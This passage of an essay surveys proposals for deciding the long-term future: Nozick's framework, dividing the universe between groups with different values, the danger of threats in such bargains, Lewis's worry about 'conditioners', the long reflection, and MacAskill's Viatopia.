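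Nozick's framework involves a kind of search, although it doesn't specify what a good life is. He expected people to try different communities and to leave or change those they disliked. Over time, this would favour communities where people were willing to stay, so the framework still selects by a measure. Willingness to stay is a poor guide to the welfare of children, or of digital servants made to enjoy serving. It also leaves out people who will never exist because no community wants a larger population, although on a linear view most of the possible value lies in such lives.

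### Dividing the universe

Groups with different values could instead divide resources and trade. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of one group that wants common-sense utopia and another that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other galaxies, both get almost everything they want. Groups that share resources may also find a use that suits them both. If one cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create beings who are very blissful and very wise.

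This leaves the universe without a common standard, but each group can still optimise its own share as much as it likes. Whether the result is mostly great depends on which view is true. If the true view is easygoing, a small share of the resources may be enough. If it is linear, its supporters need most of the resources, or trades that are nearly as good. Such trades are hard to find when the supporters of two linear views want to use every galaxy differently. Trade can be even harder when the views are similar. Two groups that want to fill the world with temples to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that wants to protect forests.

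Threats could also ruin the bargain. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. On many views, if people carried out even a few threats, the suffering would outweigh much of the good in the future. Trade works only if the people with the right values start with some power, so *Convergence and Compromise* warns against letting a small group take control.

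### Leaving no fingerprints

Anyone who chooses a permanent division also decides for every later generation. Carlsmith discusses C. S. Lewis's fear, in *The Abolition of Man*, that one generation might learn to control human nature and so decide what all its descendants would value. Lewis called the people with this control "conditioners" and compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Carlsmith notes that even if everyone alive took part in the decision, they would be a tiny minority of the people it affected.

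*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that the developers of advanced AI should prevent catastrophe, then hand the question of what to do with the universe to a process that allows moral growth. If the Romans had fixed their morals for ever 2,000 years ago, people today would consider that a tragedy, and our descendants might say the same if we fixed ours. The proposal leaves the eventual use of the universe open, but preventing catastrophe first would involve very strong steering, possibly by a small group.

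A commenter objected that no process for letting values develop is neutral. People who start with different values, or reflect in different ways, may reach different conclusions, and any choice of process reflects the values of whoever chooses it. Another commenter replied that human brains are very similar, and that people can be expected to agree about slavery even if they never agree about ice cream, where each can have the flavour they like. The objection seems right, but a process that isn't neutral can still leave later generations much freer than a fixed design would.

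### A long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then debates what the best society would be. People would postpone the final choice but still optimise for safety and for the quality of the debate. Like any delay, this is worthwhile only if people learn enough to make up for what they lose by waiting. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* adds that a short reflection would be better than a long one if it was enough.

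Reflection may not produce agreement. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if there are objective moral truths, people may find them so strange that they refuse to act on them, or avoid learning them. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same views. Even two committed hedonists would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind can have them using the fewest resources. A long reflection might therefore end in a bargain between groups that still disagree, and so lead back to dividing the universe.

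### Viatopia

MacAskill's more general proposal, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), is to aim for a society that is "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". He compares this to lost travellers who don't know where to go but can see that they should climb to higher ground. A long reflection is one form that viatopia could take.

MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. *Utopianism* means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, but the ideals of earlier generations now look horrifying, and ours may look no better to our descendants. *Protopianism*, the futurist Kevin Kelly's term, means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this isn't enough when superintelligent AI may cause many large problems at once, because people will need some way to decide which matter most.

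John Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for the societal equivalent. His provisional list includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to cooperate and trade. He would also keep many futures possible, help people to reflect on their values and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

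Viatopia does not specify which future society should aim for, but MacAskill still wants society to reach a near-best one. He would therefore optimise society's ability to find and pursue the best future, but he objects to choosing that future too early. Someone content with common-sense utopia could support almost everything on his list without seeking a better future.

MacAskill wants the arrangements that keep the future open to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. But a society that can't easily abandon reflection has already given up some options, including settling permanently for a way of life that its members think is good enough.
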